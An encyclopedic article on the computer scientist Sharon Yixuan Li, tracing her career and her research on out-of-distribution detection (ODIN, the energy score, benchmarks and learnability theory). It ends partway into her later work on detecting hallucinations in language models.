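# Sharon Yixuan Li: career and research, from a Cornell doctorate to a professorship at Wisconsin–Madison

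## Education, Facebook AI and Stanford, 2009 to 2020

Sharon Yixuan Li is an associate professor of computer sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who publishes under the name Yixuan Li. She mainly studies out-of-distribution detection, the problem of getting a trained model to recognise inputs unlike its training data.

Most machine learning assumes that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. Developers rely on this assumption when they test a model on further examples from the same source as the training data and treat the score as a forecast of how the model will do in use. In a 2020 interview with the UW-Madison Computer Sciences Department, Li called this the closed-world assumption and said it rarely holds in modern applications of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. An input from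 the same source as the training data is called in-distribution, and an input of a kind the model never trained on is called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

Li (2021), in *Making AI safe and reliable*, gives the example of a medical system that has learned a certain set of diseases and then encounters a different one. A standard classifier cannot answer "none of these". It computes a raw score, or logit, for each disease it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so it assigns all of the probability to wrong answers. It might give a single disease 95%, the same number a doctor would see for a textbook case. Li aims to build a model that abstains in such a case.

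### Shanghai and Cornell

Li earned a bachelor's degree in information engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2013, and her first journal papers were about wireless networks. In *Publications and Preprints*, Li lists two of them, from 2014 and 2015. Both analyze how much multicast traffic a network can carry. In multicast, a sender delivers the same data to several receivers at once. The 2014 paper, written with Qiuyu Peng and Xinbing Wang, also requires the network to share its capacity fairly. The 2015 paper also considers delay, in networks of moving radios that borrow spectrum from licensed users.

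Li told the UW-Madison Computer Sciences Department that she first encountered machine learning as a new doctoral student at Cornell University, in a course on the mathematical foundations of data science. John Hopcroft, a theoretical computer scientist and Turing Award winner, taught the course and became her adviser. Kilian Weinberger and Thorsten Joachims sat on her thesis committee, and Li's university page also names Weinberger as a close collaborator. She wrote her thesis on deep learning and completed the doctorate in 2017. Stanford University's *Yixuan Li*, a profile from that year, lists two internships at Google Research, in 2015 and 2016.

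Li's early work with Hopcroft was on graphs. From 2015 to 2017 the two published several papers, with Kun He, David Bindel and others, on community detection, the task of finding groups of members in a large network who have more links to one another than to everyone else. They worked on the local version, which starts from a few known members and searches outward to avoid processing the whole network. A related 2016 paper used clustering to detect fake engagement on social media. Li began working on deep learning in 2015, while this work was still going on, and used some of the graph methods there.

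### Convergent Learning

Two neural networks of the same design usually reach about the same accuracy when trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues asked whether such networks also learn the same internal features. Li and Yosinski contributed equally to the work.

The team trained four networks closely modelled on AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012. The training data came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The four networks scored between 58.65% and 58.84% on the validation images. The team then ran those images through each network and recorded how strongly every unit responded. (In a convolutional layer, a "unit" here means one filter applied across the whole image.) For unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ on the same layer of another, they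 computed the correlation

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the responses of the two units, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of those responses. A value near 1 means that the two units respond to the same things, whatever the scale of their responses.

The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so comparing two networks requires pairing their units. Li and her coauthors first matched each unit in one network with its most correlated unit in the other, allowing several units to share the same match. They then looked for the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation, using an algorithm for matching problems on graphs that Hopcroft himself had published with Richard Karp in 1973.

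Many units had a near-perfect counterpart. The share of units that lacked a partner with a correlation above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same in a check that replaced correlation with mutual information, which picks up dependence of any form.

Part of the mismatch may come from matching units in pairs. If one network uses six filters for human faces and the other uses five, one filter is left without a match, although both networks cover faces about equally well. Li and her co-authors therefore also fitted a linear map that predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough to predict one unit of the other network in the first layer, and 2.5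 in the second. Small groups of units thus represented similar features in both networks even where the individual units differed. For the third to fifth layers, the maps predicted poorly even without the penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the features were unique to each network or the fitting had failed. The evidence for a shared core is therefore strongest for the two lowest layers of networks with the same architecture and training set.

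### Snapshot Ensembles

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks, and is usually more accurate than any one of them because they make different mistakes. Li and colleagues had suggested ensembles as a use for the features that their networks did not share. However, training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. *Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to get several networks from a single training run. Gao Huang and Li contributed equally to the paper, and Weinberger and Hopcroft were among the co-authors.

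The method works through the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Under an ordinary schedule the rate starts high and drops once or twice, and the network settles into a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. Huang and Li instead split the run into $M$ cycles, using a schedule that Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter had proposed in 2016:

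$$\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right]$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps and $\alpha_0$ the starting learning rate. Within each cycle the rate falls from $\alpha_0$ almost to zero and the network settles into a minimum. The program saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot, and then the rate jumps back up, which pushes the network out of that minimum and towards another. At test time the ensemble averages the class probabilities from the last few snapshots.

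The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives error rates for a 100-layer DenseNet. Every result came from 300 passes through the training data, and the ensembles divided those passes into six parts.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.74% | 19.25% |
| Snapshots from an ordinary schedule | 3.80% | 19.30% |
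| New random weights at each cycle | 4.52% | 18.38% |
| Snapshot Ensemble | 3.44% | 17.41% |

The two middle rows show why the cycles matter. Combining copies saved during an ordinary run brought no improvement, because the early copies were inaccurate and the late ones were in the same minimum. Six networks trained from scratch were varied, but each received only a sixth of the normal training.

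On ImageNet the gain was smaller. A single 50-layer network had an error of 24.01%. Two snapshots brought it down to 23.33%, but three only to 23.96%, probably because the shorter cycles left too little time to settle. The paper's subtitle is "Train 1, get M for free", but in its own comparison on CIFAR-100, a snapshot ensemble did only about as well as two independently trained networks. The method also saves computation only during training. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that the memory and computation needed at test time still grow with every member. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) adds that early snapshots tend to be weak and late ones too alike. Still, the newer method in that paper beat snapshots only narrowly on the same budget, with an accuracy of 82.7% against 82.1% on CIFAR-100.

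### The first work on out-of-distribution detection

Li's first paper on OOD inputs, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), introduced ODIN, a detector that works on an already trained network. The three started from the observation that retraining a network on examples of unknown inputs cannot be a general solution, because there are endlessly many kinds of them. Shiyu Liang and R. Srikant were at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and the paper gives Li's affiliation as Facebook Research. Neither the paper nor Li's own accounts of the period explain how the collaboration began. Her interest in the subject goes back at least to the end of her doctorate, since Stanford University's 2017 profile, which still describes her as a doctoral candidate, lists "improving neural network safety" among her projects.

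The three kept working together. In 2018 Li, Srikant and colleagues, including Ruoyu Sun, published *Understanding the loss surface of neural networks for binary classification*, a theoretical paper on networks that sort inputs into two classes. It gives conditions on the neurons, the layers and the loss function under which every local minimum of the training loss has zero training error, along with counterexamples for networks that break the conditions.

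Li told UW–Madison's magazine in spring 2024 that, at the time of her early detection work, many researchers were trying to raise accuracy on ImageNet by a few tenths of a percentage point, while she wanted to know what a model would do with images outside its categories. When she and her collaborators presented their first detection algorithms, she said, some people openly questioned whether the problem was worth solving. She didn't name the sceptics, and she gave this account after the field had come to share her view. Some researchers already took the problem seriously. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the ODIN paper for 2018, and Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had already published the baseline detector that ODIN was meant to improve on.

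Because that baseline came earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Sharon Li* is accurate in crediting Li with "one of the first" OOD detection algorithms for deep neural networks. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Alumna Sharon Yixuan Li Awarded the 2025 Sloan Research Fellowship* (2025) incorrectly credits her with the first.

### Facebook AI, 2017 to 2019

In these years Li was a research scientist in the Computer Vision Group at Facebook AI, which put her close to the accuracy race she describes. According to RE•WORK's speaker biography, *Yixuan Li, Facebook AI (Computer Vision Group)*, she led research on visual learning with very large sets of labels. The best-documented work from this period set an ImageNet record.

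The standard method in computer vision at the time was to train a network on ImageNet, whose images were labelled by hand, and then adapt it to a specific task. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, instead trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images, then adapted them to ImageNet and other tasks. Li is sixth of the eight authors. Hashtags are free but make poor labels. As *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) explains, "#cat" may describe the picture while "#repost" does not, and people leave most of what is visible untagged. Training one of the networks on the full set took about 22 days on 336 graphics processors.

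The best network reached 85.4% on ImageNet, the highest accuracy reported at the time, compared with 79.8% for training on ImageNet alone. It used 940 million images, about a quarter of the full set, and some 1,500 hashtags that the team had picked to match ImageNet's classes. The best choice of hashtags depended on the test. On the usual 1,000 classes, the matched vocabulary did better than one of 17,000 hashtags trained on a similar number of images, but on a 9,000-class version of ImageNet, the larger vocabulary was ahead by about 7 points. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points when the team replaced a quarter of the hashtags with random ones.

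Performance got worse at locating body joints in images (65.3 against 67.0 on the standard precision score), which suggests that training on hashtags helps a network recognize what is in a picture more than where it is. Mahajan and colleagues also conceded that no other group could replicate the results, since outsiders cannot download the same images in bulk. Every image in the ImageNet test belongs to a class the adapted network was trained to recognize, so the record 85.4% is a closed-world score and does not measure what the network does with anything else, which is Li's own question.

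Two more papers from 2019 came out of Li's work at Facebook. One describes a defence against adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. The defence looks up each image's nearest neighbours in a web-scale collection. The other describes an e-commerce image classifier trained on search data.

Li wrote in 2021 that she had developed and deployed models that served billions of users, and that working with machine learning in practice strengthened her belief that the out-of-distribution (OOD) problem was important. The UW–Madison magazine also reports that industry convinced her she was on the right track. Neither account describes a specific failure she saw in industry. She also told the magazine that her university group had made much more progress than would have been possible in industry, because it could spend its time understanding how the systems work.

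### Stanford and the move to Wisconsin

Between Facebook and Wisconsin, Li spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University with the computer scientist Christopher Ré. The main paper from that year deals with models that learn the wrong cue for familiar classes, which is related to the OOD problem. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign lesions appear with a coloured bandage, while the malignant ones appear without one. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to treat the bandage as a sign that a lesion is benign, and can then miss a cancer with a bandage next to it.

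Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, proposed a repair in two stages; Li is third of the four authors. First, they train an image-translation network, a CycleGAN, to turn a picture from one subgroup of a class into a picture from another, for instance to add a bandage to a benign lesion or take it away. Then they retrain the classifier on the originals together with the altered versions, and penalise it for changing its answer between versions of the same picture. The main part of the penalty is

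$$\mathcal{L}_s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(f(\tilde{x}_z)\,\|\,\tilde{m}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of subgroups in the class, $f(\tilde{x}_z)$ is the classifier's set of class probabilities for the version of the picture in subgroup $z$, and $\tilde{m}$ is the average of those probabilities over all versions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and the penalty reaches zero when the classifier gives every version the same answer. A second change to the training makes the classifier work hardest on whichever subgroup of each class it currently handles worst.

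Li and her colleagues scored the method by its accuracy on the worst-off subgroup. For the skin lesions, this rose from 65.6% under ordinary training to 77.5%, while an earlier technique for protecting weak subgroups reached 65.0%. On a test set that pairs land birds and water birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy was 72.7% under ordinary training, 89.1% with the new method and 83.8% with the earlier technique. It is less clear how much the learned image translation contributes to these gains. When the researchers replaced it with stock alterations such as rotations and flips, the best worst-subgroup accuracy on the birds hardly changed (88.5% against 89.1%), although the gap between subgroups roughly doubled. The method also needs a subgroup label on every training picture, so someone has to notice features such as the bandages first. OOD detection can't rely on such labels, because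 nobody can label in advance the kinds of input a model hasn't seen.

Li interviewed for the Wisconsin job in Madison in March 2019. A midnight fire alarm had forced her out of her lodgings, and she told the UW-Madison Computer Sciences Department that she had not expected to get through the day. The dates she gives for her other posts suggest that the interview came before her year at Stanford. She joined the department as an assistant professor in 2020 and that autumn launched a deep learning course that covered how to build safe and reliable models.

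## Out-of-distribution detection, 2017 to 2025

### Softmax confidence and the 2016 baseline

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to check the classifier's confidence. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed rejecting any input whose highest class probability, known as the softmax confidence, falls below a threshold. They had noticed that trained networks tend to give familiar inputs higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. Their method became the baseline for the field, and it takes almost no extra computation because the network computes the probabilities anyway.

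The weakness comes from the softmax formula, which converts a classifier's logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$, one for each of $K$ classes, into a probability $e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ for class $i$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves that fraction unchanged, so the confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. In a two-class classifier, logits of 12 and 7 produce a confidence of 99.3%, and so do logits of 2 and −3, although the network responded far more strongly to the first input. An unfamiliar image can therefore get a near-certain label just by resembling one known class somewhat more than the others.

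With any detector of this kind, a stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more in-distribution ones. The usual score, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A second score, AUROC, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a more "familiar" score than a random OOD input, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

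### ODIN

ODIN, the detector that Li built with Shiyu Liang and R. Srikant, keeps the softmax confidence and changes two things around it. The first is a temperature $T$ inside the formula:

$$S_i(x;T)=\frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$

Training uses a temperature of $T=1$, but at test time ODIN raises $T$, in some cases to 1,000. At $T=1$ the exponentials push most scores close to 100%, where they are hard to tell apart. At a very high temperature the top score becomes roughly $\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{T}\right)$, where $K$ is the number of classes, $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar f$ is the average logit. The score then reflects how far the largest logit is above the average, and scores no longer cluster near 100%.

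The second change is a small alteration of the image itself:

$$\tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and the gradient shows how each pixel affects its score. ODIN shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. Adversarial attacks shift pixels in the opposite direction, to lower the score of the correct class. Liang and colleagues found that ODIN's shift can raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. ODIN then runs the altered image through the network and accepts it as familiar if the new score exceeds a threshold.

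They tested two designs, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, each trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images were either random noise or pictures from collections of objects and scenes, cropped or shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives FPR95 for one of those collections, Tiny ImageNet.

| Network and training set | Cropped: baseline | Cropped: ODIN | Shrunk: baseline | Shrunk: ODIN |
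|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.7% | 4.3% | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.8% | 17.3% | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 23.4% | 45.6% | 25.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 43.9% | 79.2% | 55.9% |

ODIN beat the baseline on FPR95 in every pairing the three tried. The drop reported in the abstract, from 34.7% to 4.3%, is one of the largest on real photographs in relative terms, though several others were larger in percentage points. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN still misclassified more than half of the shrunken images as in-distribution.

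ODIN also had some advantage in the comparison. For each collection of unfamiliar images, the team held out 1,000, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on them, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. A detector in use has no such sample to tune on. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but ODIN did much worse in later tests under stricter rules.

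### The energy score

ODIN still ignores the common level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put that level back. Weitang Liu was at the University of California, San Diego, and Li, the last of the four authors, had by then joined Wisconsin. Their score is

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The name comes from physics, where the same expression is a free energy. A low energy indicates a familiar input. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so any trained classifier already computes it, and with $T=1$ there is nothing to tune. In the two-class example above, the energies are about −12.0 and −2.0, although the confidences are identical.

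A line of algebra shows what the softmax throws away. At $T=1$,

$$\log \max_y p(y\mid x)=E(x)+f_{\max}(x)$$

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference that a detector needs. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. It assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, too close for any sensible threshold to separate. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, about four points apart. By the formula, the top logits must have been about 11.19 and 7.10, so adding them to the energies cancelled nearly all of that difference.

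The energy score cut a CIFAR-10 network's average false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) from 51.04% to 33.01% across six collections of unfamiliar images. FPR95 fell from 30.80% to 8.26% on one set of cropped scenes, but only from 59.28% to 52.79% on a set of textures. Average AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks inputs overall, rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on the textures and the house numbers.

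The team also used energy as a training target. They fine-tuned the classifier on its usual data plus a large set of assorted web images, with this extra penalty:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\!\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\!\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\right]$$

The first term penalizes familiar images whose energy rises above a limit $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalizes the web images whose energy drops below $m_{\text{out}}$. Average FPR95 fell to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks and others that trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on outlier images. Both results depend on training with outliers, an approach that Li and her ODIN co-authors had argued could not be a general solution.

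### Students and collaborators at Wisconsin

Much of the work that followed came from three of Li's students, Yiyou Sun, Xuefeng Du and Yifei Ming. Sun led the work on ReAct (2021), which clips abnormally strong activations before computing a score. Sun and Ming then worked with Li and her Wisconsin colleague Xiaojin Zhu on the 2022 paper about nearest-neighbour detection. This method measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the closest training examples, without using the logits.

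Du led the work on virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), also from 2022. The method draws artificial outliers from the sparse edges of each class in feature space and trains the classifier to separate them from real data, so it does not need real outliers. Du, Sun, Zhu and Li later used image generators to produce outliers as pictures. Robert Nowak, another Wisconsin professor, worked with Li on detectors that learn from the unlabeled data a model receives in use. Li lists more than a dozen other detection papers from 2021 to 2024, so by then the group was supplying a good share of the methods worth comparing.

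### OpenOOD: the methods on equal terms

Each of those papers used its own networks, test images and tuning rules. OpenOOD, a shared benchmark first released in 2022, was designed to standardize these. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to some 40 methods and to full-size ImageNet. Li, Sun and Du co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the group helped build a benchmark used to evaluate its own methods.

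The benchmark tunes each detector on unfamiliar images whose classes do not appear in the test. It drops the shrunken Tiny ImageNet and LSUN collections used in the ODIN experiments because they contain visible artifacts that make detection trivial. It also separates "near" OOD images, which are hard to detect, from "far" ones, which are easier. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near images show other everyday objects, while far images include digits and textures. The table gives AUROC, so higher is better.

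| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| ODIN | 82.87% | 87.96% | 74.75% | 89.47% |
| Energy score | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| VOS | 87.70% | 90.83% | not run | not run |

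On CIFAR-10, the 2016 baseline beats ODIN and roughly ties with the energy score. With ImageNet, all six methods improve on the baseline for far images, ReAct by more than eight points. For near images, the best of the six is barely a point ahead of the baseline, and nearest neighbours, the strongest of them on CIFAR-10, comes last.

These figures show that the large early margins did not carry over to other test conditions. They do not show that the original papers misreported anything, because the networks and the score are different, and the energy paper's own AUROC gain was small. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method wins across datasets.

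They also tested a more realistic version of the task, in which the familiar images include blurred, restyled or newly collected pictures of known classes. A good detector should accept a blurry picture of a dog if dogs are a known class. On ImageNet, most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC because they tended to flag such pictures as unknown.

### What the theory allows

In 2022, Li, Zhen Fang of the University of Technology Sydney and others gave a theoretical reason to doubt that any one detection method is best for every purpose. Their NeurIPS paper, "Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?", won an award at the conference. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the extended version.

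"Learnable" has a precise meaning here. Imagine a family of situations $D$, each pairing an in-distribution source with an OOD source. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled in-distribution examples $S$ and no OOD examples. It returns a classifier that either names a class or answers "unknown". Let $R_D(h)$ be the expected loss of a classifier $h$ on the mixture of both sources. Detection is learnable for a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers if some algorithm satisfies

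$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\right]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every situation in the family. In words, with enough data a single algorithm must come close to the best available classifier whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, and at a rate that holds for all of them.

Under the first impossibility theorem, no algorithm can succeed across the family of all situations, except in the trivial case where the available classifiers all draw the same line between known and unknown. The obstacle is overlap between the known and OOD sources. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both sources produce exactly the same images, and that 30% of the test images come from the OOD source. Accepting every image is then best, with an error rate of 30% compared with 70% for rejecting every image. If the OOD share were 70%, rejecting would be best. The training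 sample gives no information about that share, so no algorithm can learn which rule to choose.

Out-of-distribution detection remains unlearnable in the general case even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap. A second theorem shows this for classifiers of limited complexity (finite "VC dimension") that can accept infinitely many different inputs. Ordinary neural networks typically have finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees learnability in standard supervised learning. It does not do so here, because a finite sample always leaves some inputs unseen, and those could be in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

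Fang and colleagues prove that, when the family contains finitely many in-distribution sources and the input space is bounded, detection is possible if and only if a "compatibility" condition holds. For each in-distribution source, a single classifier must be nearly the best possible both on the familiar data and against every OOD source that might accompany it. This condition is demanding, and a practitioner cannot check it without some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be. Fang and colleagues conclude that, in practice, different settings need different algorithms.

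In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the negative result for sources that merely don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier theory. They also showed that a fixed minimum distance between the two sources is enough for learning if the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. If the familiar data also stay within a region of limited size, one bound on the amount of data holds for all cases. This fits the benchmark results, where detectors handle far images better than near ones.

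### The 2025 critique

A group at New York University and Capital One went further, arguing in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) that the whole approach is misconceived. The first author is Yucen Lily Li, a different researcher. The group accepts that current detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but objects that neither a classifier's logits nor its features show whether an input came from outside the training distribution. The logits show how unsure the classifier is between the classes it knows, and the features show how unusual an input looks to a network that learned only what it needed to separate those classes.

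In their clearest example, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and no measure of distance could recover a distinction the features did not contain. A standard distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

To estimate how much the features contain that could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both. Existing detectors consistently did worse than the oracle. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC stayed more than five points below perfect on a hard ImageNet test. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear oracle might do better and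 the shortfall shrinks slowly as networks grow.

The energy score was among four logit-based scores that performed poorly across 14 ImageNet models, with an average FPR95 above 60%. Photographs that show several objects are part of the problem. They are familiar, but the network is rightly unsure which label to give them, and the detectors could hardly tell them from unfamiliar images.

The group also questioned the idea behind the energy score, that inputs with low probability density should be rejected. An input's density under the training data is not enough to tell whether it more likely came from another source, because that also depends on the other source. In one experiment, they fitted a density model to ImageNet features and found that detection improved when they deliberately made the fit worse.

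Much of this agrees with the theorems of Fang and Sharon Li, which also show that in-distribution data alone cannot guarantee detection. Fang and colleagues recommend algorithms suited to particular settings, while the New York group wants researchers to stop relying on classifier scores and directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The New York group offers no method for doing this and finds serious faults in the obvious candidates. An extra "anything else" class works only when the training outliers resemble the ones that turn up later. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten points. The critique is most convincing for near OOD images and less so for far ones, where several detectors score above 90% on ImageNet.

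Sharon Li's group is not known to have replied, but an independent researcher did. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reported that a detector scored an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, far worse than guessing, because memos, the supposedly unknown class, were in the training data. Retraining without the memos raised the score to 91.1%. Some apparent detection failures therefore come from faults in the test that a better protocol can remove. But an audit of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, which Balachandran attributes to that pair's difficulty, so this mistake cannot explain the weak scores on the usual benchmarks. On clean data, Balachandran also found the same gap as the New York group between what can be extracted with labelled outliers and what a detector can extract without them.

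### Results in 2026

The FPR95 figures for ODIN and the energy score are now of historical interest, because they come from tiny images and from networks that few people would deploy today. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of an ImageNet ResNet-50, each trained differently. SCALE, a newer method that reshapes the network's internal activations, had the best average rank. The softmax baseline was among the lower-ranked methods.

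No detector was best throughout. ReAct and SCALE do very well on the ordinary ResNet-50, the network the field mostly tests on, but newer training recipes change the activation patterns these methods depend on. Distance-based methods, including nearest neighbours, held up more steadily. Krumpl and colleagues also found that recipes which raise accuracy above the standard network's tend to make detection slightly worse.

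Near OOD inputs remain hard to detect, especially when a model works with only one kind of image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports tests on eight such benchmarks. One detector let through only 1.09% of images from outside the domain, but 81.21% of images from within it that belonged to a class the model had never seen. The paper calls this second problem "largely unsolved". Li's example of a medical system that encounters a new disease is a near OOD case, since the scan of an unknown disease comes from the same machine as the other scans and looks much like them.

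## Research on language models and agents, 2023 to 2026

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, and its developers know which pictures they trained it on. Detectors such as the energy score rely on both facts: they use one logit per class and treat an input as familiar when it resembles the training data. A language model instead computes a softmax at every step over tokens, the words and pieces of words that can come next. Because a correct answer can be worded in thousands of ways, a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the answer differently. Companies also often keep their training text secret (Li has called for more openness), so outsiders cannot tell whether a question is in-distribution.

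A language model can answer even a familiar question falsely, for instance when its training text repeats a popular misconception. Much of the group's recent work therefore evaluates model outputs, focusing mainly on hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, describes a project in which Li uses conformal prediction to seek formal confidence guarantees for language models. For a classifier, this technique produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It is harder to apply to a language model, which writes its answer token by token and has a practically endless range of possible answers.

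In Li's publication list, the shift to language models begins in 2023 with a paper by Rheeya Uppaal, Junjie Hu and Li on using pre-trained language models to detect text from an unfamiliar domain. Two papers from 2024 deal with alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want. ARGS, by Maxim Khanov, Jirayu Burapacheep and Li, uses a reward signal to guide the model's choice of words as it writes. The other, by Shawn Im and Li, examines how a model changes during training on human feedback. Li published the 2025 and 2026 papers described below as Sharon Li instead of Yixuan Li.

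Li now divides her group's language-model research into three areas on her university page. The first is agent systems, in which models take actions, use tools or work with one another. The second is inference-time computation, the work a model does when it answers a question. Here the group studies hallucination, deception and stated reasoning that does not match how the model reached its answer. The third is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers use rewards to improve its behaviour and reasoning.

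Training a language model for the highest expected reward can make it settle on one kind of solution and stop producing other valid ones. Wendi Li and Sharon Li address this problem in a post-training paper that the ACL Anthology lists for 2026. Their method, Learning Advantage Distributions, trains the model to produce a range of responses, with better ones more likely. They report gains in both accuracy and variety on mathematics and coding tasks.

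### From unlabeled images to hallucinations

A deployed classifier receives a steady stream of inputs, some familiar and some not, and nobody labels them. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, worked out how to learn from that stream. They describe it as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}+\pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

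where $\pi$ is the unknown share of OOD inputs. They first train a classifier on labelled familiar data. For each unlabeled input they compute a gradient, which shows how the classifier's weights would have to change to fit that input better, and subtract the average gradient of the training data. Familiar inputs leave a small remainder. OOD inputs tend to leave a larger one, and a technique called singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the remainders spread most. Inputs that lie far out in that direction go into a set of likely outliers, and a second classifier learns to tell this set from the familiar data.

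The impossibility theorems of Fang and Li do not rule this method out, because the stream contains OOD examples. Du and colleagues proved that the sorting step makes few errors if there is enough data and the outliers differ enough from the familiar inputs. The guarantee covers only later outliers that come from the same source as those in the stream. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the method reached an average FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for an earlier method from Li's group that used the same kind of stream.

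Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, applied a similar idea to hallucinations. The unlabeled pool now consists of answers that a language model has already given, most of them true and some false. The team runs each question and answer through the model and records the activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes, at the last token. This gives a vector $f_i$ for each answer. After subtracting the average vector, they use singular value decomposition to find the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the answers spread most, with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ that measure the spread. Each answer gets the score

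$$\zeta_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

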